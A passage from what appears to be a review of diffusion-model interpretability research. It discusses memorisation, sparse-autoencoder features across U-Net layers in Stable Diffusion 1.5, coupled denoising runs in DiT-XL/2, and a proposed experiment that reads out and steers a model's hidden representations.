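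The peak also depends on whether the model has memorised its training images. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained U-Nets on between 256 and 32,768 CIFAR-10 images. With the larger sets, accuracy peaked at intermediate noise, but with the smallest it fell as noise increased. A model trained on 4,096 images had a peak early in training but lost it as its outputs began to copy the training images. Researchers could use the peak as an internal check for memorisation before running a noise-then-denoise experiment.

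### Why depth is not a scale of abstraction

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) found that features in a diffusion model don't become steadily more abstract with depth the way they do in a classifier. They studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, a U-Net that works on latents, using an empty text prompt. To find interpretable features, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each list of activations using a small number of learned features, here 32.

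Each of the 1,000 most active features has a score, which is the standard deviation of the class numbers of the ten pictures that activated it most. A lower score means that the pictures come from fewer classes, or from classes with similar numbers. The table gives the average score for the bottleneck (the middle of the U-Net) and for three successive blocks of the up path.

| Layer | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 objects | ImageNet classes |
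|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| Block 0 | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Block 1 | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.3 |
| Block 2 | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

The bottleneck's features were best at separating the varied objects in Caltech-101 and ImageNet, while block 1's were best at separating pet breeds. Kim and colleagues conclude that features go from coarse to fine and back to coarse along the network. In DiT, the middle layers' features were best at separating breeds.

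On the pet dataset, ten random pictures from 37 equally common breeds would score about 10, so 8.59 is only a modest improvement. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, random pictures would score about 270, so all four layers did well. The scores also depend on how each dataset numbers its classes. In a separate test that avoids both problems, a small classifier identified the breed correctly 88.6% of the time from block 1 and 70.0% from the bottleneck.

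The best noise level also differed. Breeds were easiest to read at step 25 of 1000 and Caltech-101 objects at step 200, and the scores for both were worse by step 500. This agrees with the finding that fine distinctions tolerate less noise than broad ones. But Kim and colleagues did not regenerate any pictures, and a feature that is hard to read at step 500 may still survive in the regenerated picture.

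Anyone who replaced ConvNeXt with the diffusion model's own layers would have to work out what each layer represents before interpreting the order of the curves. The last layers of a U-Net lead back to pixels, so a crossing between the curves for early and late layers wouldn't mean what it does in a classifier.

### Global and local structure in a diffusion transformer

Albrychiewicz and colleagues come closest to measuring both outputs and activations in one model. They coupled two denoising runs of DiT-XL/2 and found that the final pictures needed far fewer coupled steps to agree in broad structure than to agree in detail. The gap was about 39 to 41 of the 100 steps at all but the weakest coupling.

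They also recorded the difference between the two runs' activations at each of the model's 28 layers. They split this difference into leading directions, where the runs differed most at the start, and trailing directions, where the initial difference was smaller. For each direction, they measured how much of the initial difference remained at the step where the final pictures begin to match.

Without coupling, the leading and trailing directions behaved similarly through most of the network but diverged sharply in the last five or so layers, where more of the trailing differences remained. Albrychiewicz and colleagues interpret this as the internal counterpart of broad structure settling before detail. However, they define the directions by the size of the initial differences between activations, not by their effect on the picture. They caution that "global" and "local" refer only to their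 measurements of the final pictures.

The two measurements also responded differently to coupling. At a coupling strength of 0.3, the internal separation had almost disappeared, but the gap of about 40 steps between broad structure and detail remained. The internal separation therefore can't be the only cause of the order in which features settle. Albrychiewicz and colleagues suggest that the measurements differ because of the decoder, which turns latents into pictures, and the accumulation of many denoising steps.

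The output measurement agrees with the noise-then-denoise results for coarse and fine structure. It doesn't test whether the class is lost or whether parts survive, because the model received the same class label in every run and nobody added noise to real photographs. The study also used a random sampler for the pictures but a deterministic one for the activations.

### Measuring both in one model

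No published study appears to have noised and regenerated real samples while recording the same diffusion model's activations. The grammar would be the best place to start such a study, because its hidden symbols are known. Researchers could train a diffusion model on grammar samples, train readouts to estimate each hidden symbol from the model's activations, and compare the estimates with exact belief propagation at every noise level. In the small grammar, hiding the third leaf of 1 2 1 3 leaves the right-hand part equally likely to be M or N. If the activations encode the same probabilities that belief propagation computes, a readout should give M and N a probability of one half each.

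A successful readout would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers could shift the activations towards M, which requires a 1 in the gap, or towards N, which requires a 3, and let the network finish. If the network then produced the number that matched the shift, it would be using its representation of the hidden part to fill the gap.

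In the equivalent test with photographs, researchers would regenerate the same noisy picture of a dog a hundred times, using a model trained without labels, and record its activations as it removes the noise. Readouts for "dog" and for ear shape should predict how often each survives. Researchers could then shift only the activations that encode the animal. If the dog became a jaguar but kept its ears, the model would be representing the part separately from the whole, which the similarity curves alone can't show.
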